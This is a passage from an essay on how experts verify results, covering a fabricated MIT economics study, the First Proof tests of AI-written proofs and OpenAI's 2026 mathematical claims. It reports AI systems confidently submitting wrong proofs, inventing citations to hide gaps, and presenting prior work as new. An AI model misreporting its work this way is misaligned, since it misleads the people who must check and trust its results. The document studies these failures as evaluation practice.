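Dividing by r³ shows that this is the familiar claim. The left side becomes approximately the share of a large ball that the spheres fill, and the right side becomes π/√18 + c/r, which approaches 74 per cent as r grows. A person needs this explanation to know what the proof assistant has verified, although the verification does not depend on it.

The word "packing" needs a definition too. Spheres of radius 1 don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart, so someone might define a packing as a set of points in which any two points u and v are at least 2 apart. If the definition doesn't require u and v to be different, it also applies when they are the same point, which is at distance 0 from itself. Only the empty set would then count as a packing. That would make the formula true, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of a few lines that has nothing to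 do with spheres.

Projects that use more than one proof assistant must also ensure that a theorem proved in one system, such as Isabelle, means the same thing when it serves as a premise in another, such as HOL Light. In 2009, the Flyspeck team hoped eventually to put the whole proof into a single system, and programs for translating between proof assistants already existed.

People still have to compare the definitions and the final statement with the informal theorem, and they can defer to one another on this, as they do on proofs. But they usually have much less to read. A specialist could read the statement of the Kepler conjecture and the definitions behind it without reading the proof, so it is realistic to ask several people to do this separately. The task is harder when the theorem uses new concepts that few people understand, and the risk is greater when an AI system writes both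 the Lean statement and its proof. A list of people who have rerun the program doesn't show whether any of them compared the statement with the theorem.

Formal verification also used to take too much work for ordinary papers. In 2009, Hales and his colleagues called Flyspeck the most complex formal proof anyone had attempted, and Greiffenhagen wrote in 2023 that computer checking was still not standard practice. After finding the mistake in his motivic paper, Voevodsky wondered who would catch errors in his harder work if simpler arguments took years to correct. In *Univalent Foundations*, an essay based on a lecture, Voevodsky (2014) said that he was already doing his mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes or about how to convince others.

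## The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery

A paper based on a company's private records, unlike a published proof, can't contain everything a specialist needs to check it. Readers can examine the method and the tables, but they have to take the author's word that the records exist. In late 2024, many economists, journalists and officials took the word of Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two of his professors, both among the world's best-known economists, praised his paper in a national newspaper. Less than six months after he posted it online, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data.

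The paper was about AI, but nobody has shown that AI produced it. The case is therefore evidence about how people sign off on one another's work, but not direct evidence about how they treat AI-generated results.

### The claimed experiment

Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described a trial in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials. It introduced the tool in three waves about six months apart, starting in May 2022, and chose at random which of its 221 research teams got it first. Toner-Rodgers could then compare teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it. Without the random choice, the most capable teams might have adopted the tool first and had better results for unrelated reasons.

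He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patent applications and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes. The output of the top tenth of scientists rose by 81 per cent, while the bottom third gained little. This result was new, because earlier studies of AI in writing and coding had found that it helped weaker workers most. He also reported that 82 per cent of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

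### Praise and spread

Lahart (2024) reported the professors' reactions in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, a Wall Street Journal article of 30 December. "It's fantastic," said Daron Acemoglu, who had won the Nobel prize in economics that autumn. "I was floored," said David Autor, a leading labour economist.

By then the paper was well known. The economics blog Marginal Revolution had posted its abstract in November. That same month, Toner-Rodgers presented it at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, and testimony to Congress cited it. In early December, Nature's news item *A firm randomly assigned its scientists AI* (2024) described it as a controlled study of more than 1,000 researchers. Toner-Rodgers had also submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's top journals, and according to his website, the editors had invited him to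 revise and resubmit it.

A March 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. On 1 April, Lagarde (2025), the president of the European Central Bank, cited the paper in *The transformative power of AI* as evidence that AI helps high performers most at complex tasks. She also cited two other studies for this point, one on running a business and one on investing.

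Some of the numbers changed as they spread, as the irrigation figures had. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (30 April 2025) reported patent applications as patents obtained and prototypes as products. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote in a blog post on the paper that scientists with the tool spent 74 per cent of their time evaluating its suggestions, whereas Toner-Rodgers had written that the time they spent on this rose by 74 per cent.

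### Doubts, review and disavowal

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, was sceptical when the paper first appeared. According to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by a writer with a background in materials science, he mainly objected that a material's novelty is hard to define. That objection would have been fair even if the experiment had been real.

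Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, sent the email that set off the investigation. Much of what is publicly known about the case comes from Dugan and Lahart's November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. They report that Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, a week after the Journal's earlier article. He thought the tool seemed too good for its supposed date. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret. Raising these doubts required some knowledge of AI and the industry, but no access to the data.

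The professors began to investigate, and in February they took the case to MIT's committee on discipline. On 31 January, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web domain corningresearch.com. The organisation found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controlled the domain could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning, though it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

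On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same in a joint statement and added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the paper from arXiv, the online archive where he had posted it. He had not done so, and MIT understood that only an author can withdraw a paper, so it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Student privacy law kept MIT from disclosing the outcome of its review, so its announcement does not explain what was wrong with the data.

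Toner-Rodgers, who is no longer at MIT, gave other students a different account in a message in May. He said that the data were real but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the whole study.

### What the professors had seen

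Acemoglu attended a lunchtime talk in June 2024 where Toner-Rodgers presented a preliminary version of the paper. Autor had heard the idea earlier that year. In the paper, Toner-Rodgers thanks both for their guidance, along with 19 other people. Neither Acemoglu nor Autor has said publicly whether he saw the raw data or spoke to anyone at the company, and both declined to discuss the investigation. MIT's economists have since talked about scrutinising the raw data behind graduate students' papers, which suggests that they had not routinely done so.

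Dugan and Lahart also obtained two early drafts. In the April 2024 draft the scientists worked in 421 teams, and in the September draft they worked in 221. The share of idea generation that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57 per cent. A supervisor who compared the drafts would have had reason to ask why 200 teams had gone, even though numbers can change as a student cleans up a dataset. Autor would not say whether he had seen the April draft, though he called the questions legitimate.

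The paper's conclusions depended on several different things being true, and no one group of experts could judge them all.

| Question | Who could judge it | Scrutiny known from before MIT's review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would a random introduction in waves reveal the tool's effect? | Economists | Seminar audiences heard the design and received it well |
| Do the measures of new materials make sense? | Materials scientists | Palgrave doubted the measure of novelty |
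| Could a tool introduced in 2022 work this well? | Machine-learning researchers | Elkan doubted it |
| Did the trial happen, and are the records real? | The company, or anyone who could ask it | None on public record until Elkan's email |

The materials science was probably the weakest of the parts an outsider could examine. The BS Detector points out that Toner-Rodgers scored each new material by its distance from target values for properties such as how much it bends light. A company may care more about whether a material is durable and cheap to make, which is harder to reduce to one number. The post also calls it hard to believe that an economics student did a demanding comparison of crystal structures alone and put the result in an appendix.

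Economists could also have found errors in the economics part of the paper. One appendix table gives an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 and marks it as significant at the 1 per cent level. The estimate is only 1.86 times its standard error, which is too small to be significant even at the 5 per cent level.

There is a larger discrepancy in the table that is supposed to confirm the random assignment. For each characteristic, Toner-Rodgers reports the biggest normalised difference between any two waves. This is the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread within them:

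(m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2).

For a share p, the variance s² is p(1−p). Specialists in metals made up 34 per cent of the first wave and 20 per cent of the third, so the normalised difference should be

0.14 / √((0.224 + 0.16)/2) = 0.32.

The table gives 0.04. The imbalance could be due to chance, since the third wave had only 41 teams, and genuine papers contain errors too. But a reader with a calculator could have found this error in a few minutes, and it is in the table meant to support the experiment's design. Either nobody who praised the paper checked the figure, or those who did thought the error wasn't worth mentioning.

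### From praising the method to vouching for the data

An economist who calls a paper fantastic presumably means that the question is important, the design is clever and the results are striking, assuming the data are real. That assumption is usually safe, and Dugan and Lahart note that economics departments had largely escaped scandals of this kind. But it goes unstated, so a newspaper reader can't tell that the economist has assumed the data are real rather than checked them.

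Suppose readers are at first 97 per cent sure that the data are real, because invented studies are rare, and 60 per cent sure that the conclusions follow if the data are real. The chance that the paper supports its conclusions is then 0.97 × 0.6, or about 58 per cent. Praise from experts in the method might raise the second figure to 95 per cent and the overall chance to about 92 per cent. If readers then learn something that leaves only an even chance that the data are real, the overall chance falls to about 48 per cent, and no further praise for the method can raise it above 50 per cent. Praise may even count slightly against the data, because someone who invents results can choose ones that experts will admire.

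Readers also had reasons to think that the professors had looked further. They were the student's mentors, and outsiders tend to assume that a mentor has seen the material a student is working from. They also disagreed about AI. Acemoglu doubted that it would do much for productivity, Autor was more hopeful, and the results challenged both of them. Approval from two people with opposing views is normally stronger evidence than approval from two allies, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. That applies to the paper's economics, but as far as anyone outside MIT knows, both professors relied on the student's word that the trial had taken place, so their approval added no evidence that it had.

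Someone who knew the company's name could easily have checked whether the trial had happened by asking an employee, reached through the company's switchboard rather than an address the author supplied. Outsiders couldn't do this because the company was anonymous. Keeping a company's name confidential is common in research on firms and often legitimate, but it means that only the few people the author confides in can check.

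### A cascade or two trusted names

Little of what is known about this case fits the strict definition of an information cascade, because most people who repeated the findings had no evidence of their own about whether the data existed. The professors' published praise can't explain the blog post, the seminar, the congressional testimony or the Nature item, because all four came before it. The MIT affiliation and the names in the acknowledgements may have helped the paper spread, as Vernon Smith's name helped with referees, but a polished paper on a popular question might have spread anyway.

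From January, the two names clearly mattered to some people. Wladawsky-Berger writes that the Journal's article caught his attention partly because its photograph showed the student between two economists whose work he had followed for years. On 10 January, *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025), an MIT web page, repeated that both professors had "raved" about the research. The page appeared five days after Elkan's email, and a reader could easily have taken it for a new endorsement by the university.

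The closest thing to a cascade appears in a comment under the BS Detector's post. An applied economist recalls skimming the paper and noticing that the company had too many researchers and that the work was too much for one author, but also envying what MIT students could do. The commenter wrote this after the disavowal and may remember the doubt as stronger than it was. But if other readers had similar doubts and kept them to themselves, the public discussion would have looked just as it did.

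This looks like many people relying on one unverified source, with two famous names making it seem safer. As in a cascade, a little contrary evidence was enough to reverse the professors' endorsement, because they were willing to reconsider it. One email from an outsider prompted them to investigate, and within about a month they had reported their own student. But the doubts stayed private for more than four months, so people who were relying on the praise could not react to them. In that time, the congressional report, Lagarde's speech and the Quanta article all appeared, and Toner-Rodgers presented the work to a Materials Research Society workshop on 5 March. MIT had to protect the student's rights and could not have announced an accusation as a finding, but a brief note that the paper was under review might have prevented some of this.

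### Citations after May 2025

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often researchers have cited the paper since MIT disavowed it. A raw total would be hard to interpret because some later authors cite the paper as an example of misconduct.

Individual corrections have been uneven. Wladawsky-Berger added a postscript to his post. In July 2026, the European Central Bank's online text of Lagarde's speech still cited the paper without a correction. Quanta Magazine left its article intact but added an editor's note and put an asterisk beside every reference to the study. One asterisk follows a passage about the scientists' reported unhappiness with the tool, a finding that may not be real. In that passage, Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers the plausible explanation that the scientists had come to feel like technicians carrying out the machine's ideas.

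## First Proof and the refereeing of AI-written proofs

First Proof is a series of public tests in which AI systems try to prove statements that mathematicians have already proved but not yet published. It ran three batches in 2026. In the first, anyone could comment on the AI-written proofs, and nobody graded them. For the second, the organisers recruited referees to judge anonymised proofs and report separately, which is close to Banerjee's remedy for herding.

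### A week in February

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper with ten questions that had come up in their own research. They kept the answers encrypted until 14 February, while anyone could try the questions on any AI system. They left the discussion of which AI-written proofs were right to a public message board.

The organisers had also tried the questions on AI models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models could produce a confident proof for every question, but only two of the proofs were correct. A model's own claim to have proved something was therefore worth very little as a sign-off.

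The organisers never officially verified the results (Castelvecchi 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*), so the round has no agreed score. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits Google and OpenAI with at least partly solving eight, and the public with three. Moskowitz adds that the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to vet.

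### OpenAI's proof of problem 2

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, after a week's work with a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, the company believed at least six of them had "a high chance of being correct". His list, quoted in The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, included problem 2. Other mathematicians almost immediately pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, OpenAI listed only the other five and said it now believed its proof of problem 2 was incorrect, based on the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by the community.

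OpenAI's statement did not explain the error, name the experts or say how many of them had read that proof. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one expert or several mistakenly approved it, or whether any had objected. For some problems, OpenAI's staff picked the best of several attempts. This selection removes proofs with flaws the staff can see, but a proof with a flaw they can't see may look like the best of the set. For some problems, the company also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented, so the experts were partly judging text they had helped to improve.

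One wrong proof in six is consistent with the original announcement having been careful. If "a high chance" meant an 85 per cent chance that each proof was correct, and the errors were independent, there was a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the six would be wrong. Readers who took the announcement to mean that OpenAI had solved six problems claimed more than the company had.

The mistake lasted less than a week, whereas doubts about the MIT materials paper stayed private for more than four months. OpenAI had published the whole proof, so anyone with a doubt could point to a particular step, and it had hedged its claim, which made it easier to withdraw. The organisers also had a correct answer to compare it with, and the person who had set the problem knew where the difficulty was. When an AI system is claimed to have settled an open problem, as OpenAI's systems were later in the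 year, specialists can still check a published proof for errors, but they have no known solution to guide them and perhaps less reason to spend the time.

### Referees who graded separately

The organisers ran the second batch themselves, between 28 May and 1 June. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call AI models many times, partly to check earlier answers. The harnesses were ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), Momus (Princeton) and one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions to grade.

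*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the solutions. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions only for clarification, and had to reach their own judgements. Hiding the names kept a company's reputation from influencing the verdict the way Vernon Smith's name influenced referees of his finance paper.

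Each referee rated a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass. Referees who weren't sure how serious a gap was had to treat the revision as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and wouldn't need to check the result themselves. A pass therefore meant that the proof was correct or that its errors were easy to repair. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written or left out essential citations.

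The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, five of them as essentially flawless. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil did best, with six passes.

The editors also published every referee's report, so readers could see refusals as well as approvals. In February, by contrast, OpenAI may have heard doubts from experts that it never mentioned.

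### How often the referees disagreed

The agreement between referees of the same proof gives some idea of how reliable one expert's approval is. In their written summaries, the editors reported the referees' positions on 25 of the 39 solutions.

| Referees' positions, according to the editors' summaries | Solutions |
| --- | --- |
| All who recorded a grade gave the same one | 21 |
| All judged the proof correct, but the summary doesn't give every grade | 2 |
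| Referees favoured different grades | 2 |
| The summary doesn't count positions | 14 |

Both disagreements were between neighbouring grades, and across all 25, no referee passed a proof that another failed. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions to wording that was hard to understand. In the other case, the referees disagreed over whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

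Suppose each referee is wrong about passing or failing a proof with probability e, and their errors are independent. Two referees then disagree with probability

2e(1−e).

If referees were right only 70 per cent of the time, as in the earlier examples, they would disagree on 42 per cent of proofs, and the chance of no disagreements in 25 proofs would be about 1 in 800,000. With an error rate of e = 0.06, they would disagree on 11 per cent of proofs, and the chance of no disagreements in 25 would be 1 in 20. So the referees were probably right at least 94 per cent of the time, if their errors were independent.

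If a referee is right 94 per cent of the time, their approval multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 16, compared with 2.3 for a referee who is right 70 per cent of the time. About 44 per cent of the solutions in June passed, so one approval from the more accurate referee would raise the chance that a randomly chosen solution was correct from 44 to 92 per cent.

The 14 other solutions could lower this estimate. If the referees had disagreed about whether to pass each one, the disagreement rate would be 36 per cent and each approval would multiply the odds by only a little over 3. That assumption is much too pessimistic, because several of those solutions were plainly incomplete or assumed what they had to prove. Readers could get a firmer number from the published reports.

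Shared errors among the referees are a more serious difficulty. If two referees miss the same gap, they agree, and the calculation counts them as right. Each problem had one small panel that graded all its solutions, and the 25 solutions cover only seven problems, so a misunderstanding shared by one panel could affect up to four verdicts. Discussion may also have reduced the disagreements. Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees "debated" one grade and "reached consensus" about another solution, which suggests more contact than requests for clarification. The true value of an approval could therefore be well below 16.

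### One gap and two grades

The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 all found the same gap but disagreed about what to call it. The problem concerns matroids, which are abstract structures that record when things such as vectors or the edges of a network are independent of one another. The question is whether a symmetry that reverses the ordering of a matroid's parts extends to a larger collection of geometric objects, and it does.

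A crucial step in the solution was the claim that a certain formula describes a nested series of such objects. The solution presented this as a known fact and cited two references, but one proved it only in a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees knew of no proof in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time on ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

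The grading rules call for major revisions if a solution's strategy is sound but a step requires significant work, and for rejection if the strategy isn't clearly salvageable. The editors chose rejection. A referee who saw no clear route to proving the missing fact could agree, but one who expected it to be provable could reasonably choose major revisions.

Everyone agreed that the solution wasn't a proof, so the disagreement casts little doubt on that conclusion. But a bare sign-off could have hidden the gap, which came into the open because the experts had to grade it. The theorem was true, the strategy was reasonable and the missing claim was probably true, so an expert asked only "Is this likely to be right?" might well have said yes.

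A system's overall score can also depend on where graders set the pass mark. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system gave six or seven correct answers and attributes the uncertainty to a "somewhat murky" pass mark.

### Detail in the wrong places

Referees repeatedly found AI-written proofs that covered routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 was generally lucid but offered only a vague paragraph at the crucial step. It relied on standard arguments that weren't sufficient and cited important works unrelated to the claim. The careful treatment of easy material would mislead a reader who judged the proof by it, but a referee who slows down when the writing becomes vague, as many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees do, would have a good chance of catching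 the problem.

False citations can hide the gap better, because they make an unproved step look like a known result. In its solution to problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially what it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but someone who trusted the reference would have found the rest of the argument valid.

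The same system made a subtler mistake in its solution to problem 5, where the task was to decide whether an equation driven by random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The solution relied on a published result that holds from almost every starting point, but used it as if it held from every one. This property is described in the solution as "the key point". A second equilibrium could be confined to the exceptional starting points, and the proof had to rule this out. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating the error.

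Two systems can also make a similar mistake. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both based their solutions to problem 3 on a pair of similar lemmas, attributed to sources that contained neither. The harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model, so a reader who took the matching arguments as confirmation would probably have counted one model's error twice.

Referees also flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the solutions. Some solutions didn't credit earlier work, which doesn't make a proof wrong but leaves the checker without a useful comparison. Three solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, and two of them never cited it. A referee who doesn't know Schwartz's paper has to check the whole argument as if it were new, instead of concentrating on what the AI system changed.

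A flaw can be hard to find even when the whole argument is written out, and checkers can also see flaws that aren't there. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses two proofs that Aletheia, Google's system for mathematics, wrote for problem 7 from the February round. One contains a well-hidden fatal error about "multiplicity", and the other is valid. Specialists working on this problem usually assume by convention that certain groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, although this isn't true in general. A checker who didn't know the convention might object to that assumption and overlook the real error.

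All this means that checking takes a lot of expert time. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions", and some correct proofs took hours to decipher. Thirty people spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half per solution, and no solution could be longer than 12 pages. At the same rate per page, the 400-page proof in the earlier examples would need at least 50 days of expert time. Few results will attract that much attention, which limits how often anyone can use separate refereeing on this scale.

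### What the referees still shared

The people who set the problems suggested the referees. They know who is qualified, but they may also suggest people who share their training. One referee of problem 2 complained that a solution cited other papers but not "mine". Schwartz wrote the missing paper and also set the problem, so he was apparently judging attempts at his own question. He was probably the person best able to spot an error in them, but his presence would make the panel less independent of the human solution.

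In their reports, referees compared the AI-written proofs with the human solutions, so they evidently knew what a correct argument looked like. They could quickly dismiss an attempt to prove the opposite of the right answer, such as Momus's on problems 1 and 8. They were therefore probably more accurate in June than they would be on a new result. An error in a human solution might also have misled the whole panel. A single referee, also suggested by the author, had checked each human solution beforehand.

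The editors then merged the reports into one verdict. This makes little difference when referees agree, and readers can consult the reports when they don't. A separate study, *RMA* (2026), had at least three experts review each AI-written proof of the February problems. It used a stricter rule, counting a proof as correct only if every expert approved it and calling any split inconclusive. The same rule wouldn't have changed any of the 25 pass-or-fail verdicts in June for which the referees' positions are clear, but it would make a future split visible in the verdict.

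### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems on ten more problems between 2 and 5 October. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October, again without knowing which system had written each solution. The organisers published the results on 14 October. Each problem was solved by at least one system, if faults of citation and exposition are ignored.

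| System | Main AI model or models | Correct solutions out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, but the editors passed only six of its solutions. The seventh is most likely problem 6, where ProofCouncil returned no answer but the editors thought it would plausibly have succeeded without the technical fault. The October problems were also different, with human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, so the two totals don't measure improvement precisely.

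First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes how referees began scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which let outsiders distinguish a wrong proof from a correct one with poor references. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, although seven were correct. Seven of ProofCouncil's solutions had adequate citations, but a third of its solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Correct proofs can therefore still be hard to check.

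According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Each submission again had two or three referees. If a solution's score is the average of theirs, a solution with two referees would just pass if one gave it 1 and the other gave it 0. A reader who sees only that a solution counted as correct would have to look at the individual reports to rule out such a split.

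Negative scores also gave systems a reason to withhold a doubtful proof. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and no answer earns 0. A system with probability p of being right expects a score of

p − (1−p) = 2p − 1

if it submits, so it should do so only when p is above one half. Under this rule, the decision to submit becomes a weak sign-off by the system itself, whereas in February the models had offered a confident proof of everything.

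Siege was the system that visibly used this option, declining five problems. Three of its five submissions were correct, a lower proportion than for GPT-6 Astra, which answered all ten problems and got seven right. Five submissions are too few to show how well Siege can judge its own work. But declining spared the referees up to five wrong proofs. First Proof's next round, in January 2027, could test whether other systems can do the same without withholding correct proofs.

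## OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 and who checked them

First Proof's organisers chose the referees and published their reports. When OpenAI announced solutions to open problems in 2026, it decided who saw the proofs first, and nobody had a human solution to compare them with. Outside checking varied greatly between May and October. Nine mathematicians reworked the first proof until they could present it as their own argument. The last of the four main releases contained 722 manuscripts, and OpenAI had fully verified only about half of the results.

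### Nine mathematicians and the unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than n such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) of them.

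Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gave a shorter version of the proof. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with a sequence of ever larger ones, each of which also yields a set of points in the plane. In the mathematicians' version, if f measures the size of the number system, the set has at most Aᶠ points and at least ½Bᶠ pairs one unit apart. A and B stay fixed as f grows, and B is larger than A. A set of n points therefore has at least

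½ n^(log B / log A)

such pairs, and the exponent stays above 1 however large the set becomes. It exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. One of the nine, Will Sawin, soon improved it in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). A week after the announcement, Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, gave Sawin's exponent as about 1.014 and treated the conjecture as disproved.

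The nine did not review the proof separately. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the number theory it used, and he writes that he quickly convinced himself. Timothy Gowers first heard of it from an OpenAI mathematician on a video call, and the next morning he and the other authors received an email about it. They published one joint proof, followed by signed remarks from each.

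The nine experts also did different amounts of checking. Gowers writes that he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail, but that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had asked him for a quick opinion. Greiffenhagen's editors seek this kind of opinion before anyone checks a proof. A newspaper reader who counted nine experts would have counted Gowers among the people who had verified the argument, although he says he had not.

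Even so, this is a good case for expert sign-off, mainly because the group reworked the proof. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used several. The group rebuilt the argument around that idea and made parts of it more general. People who shorten a proof have to work out what each step is for, so they are much less likely to miss a false step than the seminar audiences who trusted Voevodsky's lemma. The group also published the complete argument in a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory are enough background to follow it, so many mathematicians could check it themselves.

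OpenAI contacted these readers and could have picked people who were reluctant to object, but at least one of them, Thomas Bloom, had already publicly disputed a claim by OpenAI staff. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and how colleagues at the company repeated the claim. Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". He had marked the problems as open because he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. When Bloom called the unit distance proof "completely valid" in May 2026, his approval counted for more because he had shown that he would say so if OpenAI was wrong.

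Two Lean versions of the proof followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one with 14,831 lines and mentions another, by a system called Aleph Prover, with about 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems about number fields, so neither verifies them. The team behind the shorter version checked its statements of the theorems against the original sources by hand, and number theorists have long relied on both theorems. Other researchers have since refined the bound, for example in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

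Wang warns that checking went smoothly partly because the argument was short, and that participants might have been less willing to put time into the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, points out that this success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

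### Correct results with missing credit

At the start of August, OpenAI released ten results from its next model, Astra, in a paper of nearly 250 pages. The company put the total cost of the model's output at $2,000. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that outside experts soon objected to two of the most exciting results. In the magazine's account, neither objection was that a theorem was false.

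One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as new, although Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published it in 2016. Miller accused the company of deliberately disregarding earlier work and said this pointed to research misconduct. The overlap with the 2016 paper is much easier to establish than whether OpenAI acted deliberately.

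The other result concerns groups, the structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's paper gives one that is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned until he found that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but he objected to the press release, which had claimed that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was more generous and called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

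OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. It told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper.

A referee can check every step of a proof without knowing who first thought of it. Noticing a missing citation requires knowing the particular earlier paper, and Miller knew it because the paper was his. A referee's approval of a proof as correct is therefore little evidence of whether the work is new or how much of the progress belongs to the AI system. Wood had raised the same problem in May. When human authors leave out related work, colleagues assume they did not know about it, but she finds that hard to assume of a system that is in some sense familiar with the whole literature.

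Many mathematicians had already asked companies to follow academic rules. After a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, a working group of 16 researchers spent eight months writing the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. According to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*, they published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration asks that commercial uses of AI meet the standards expected of academic research, and recognises that AI offers major opportunities, according to a University of Edinburgh summary. The group was also concerned about secrecy. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three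 difficult competition problems, but its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

### Navier–Stokes, announced on a press call

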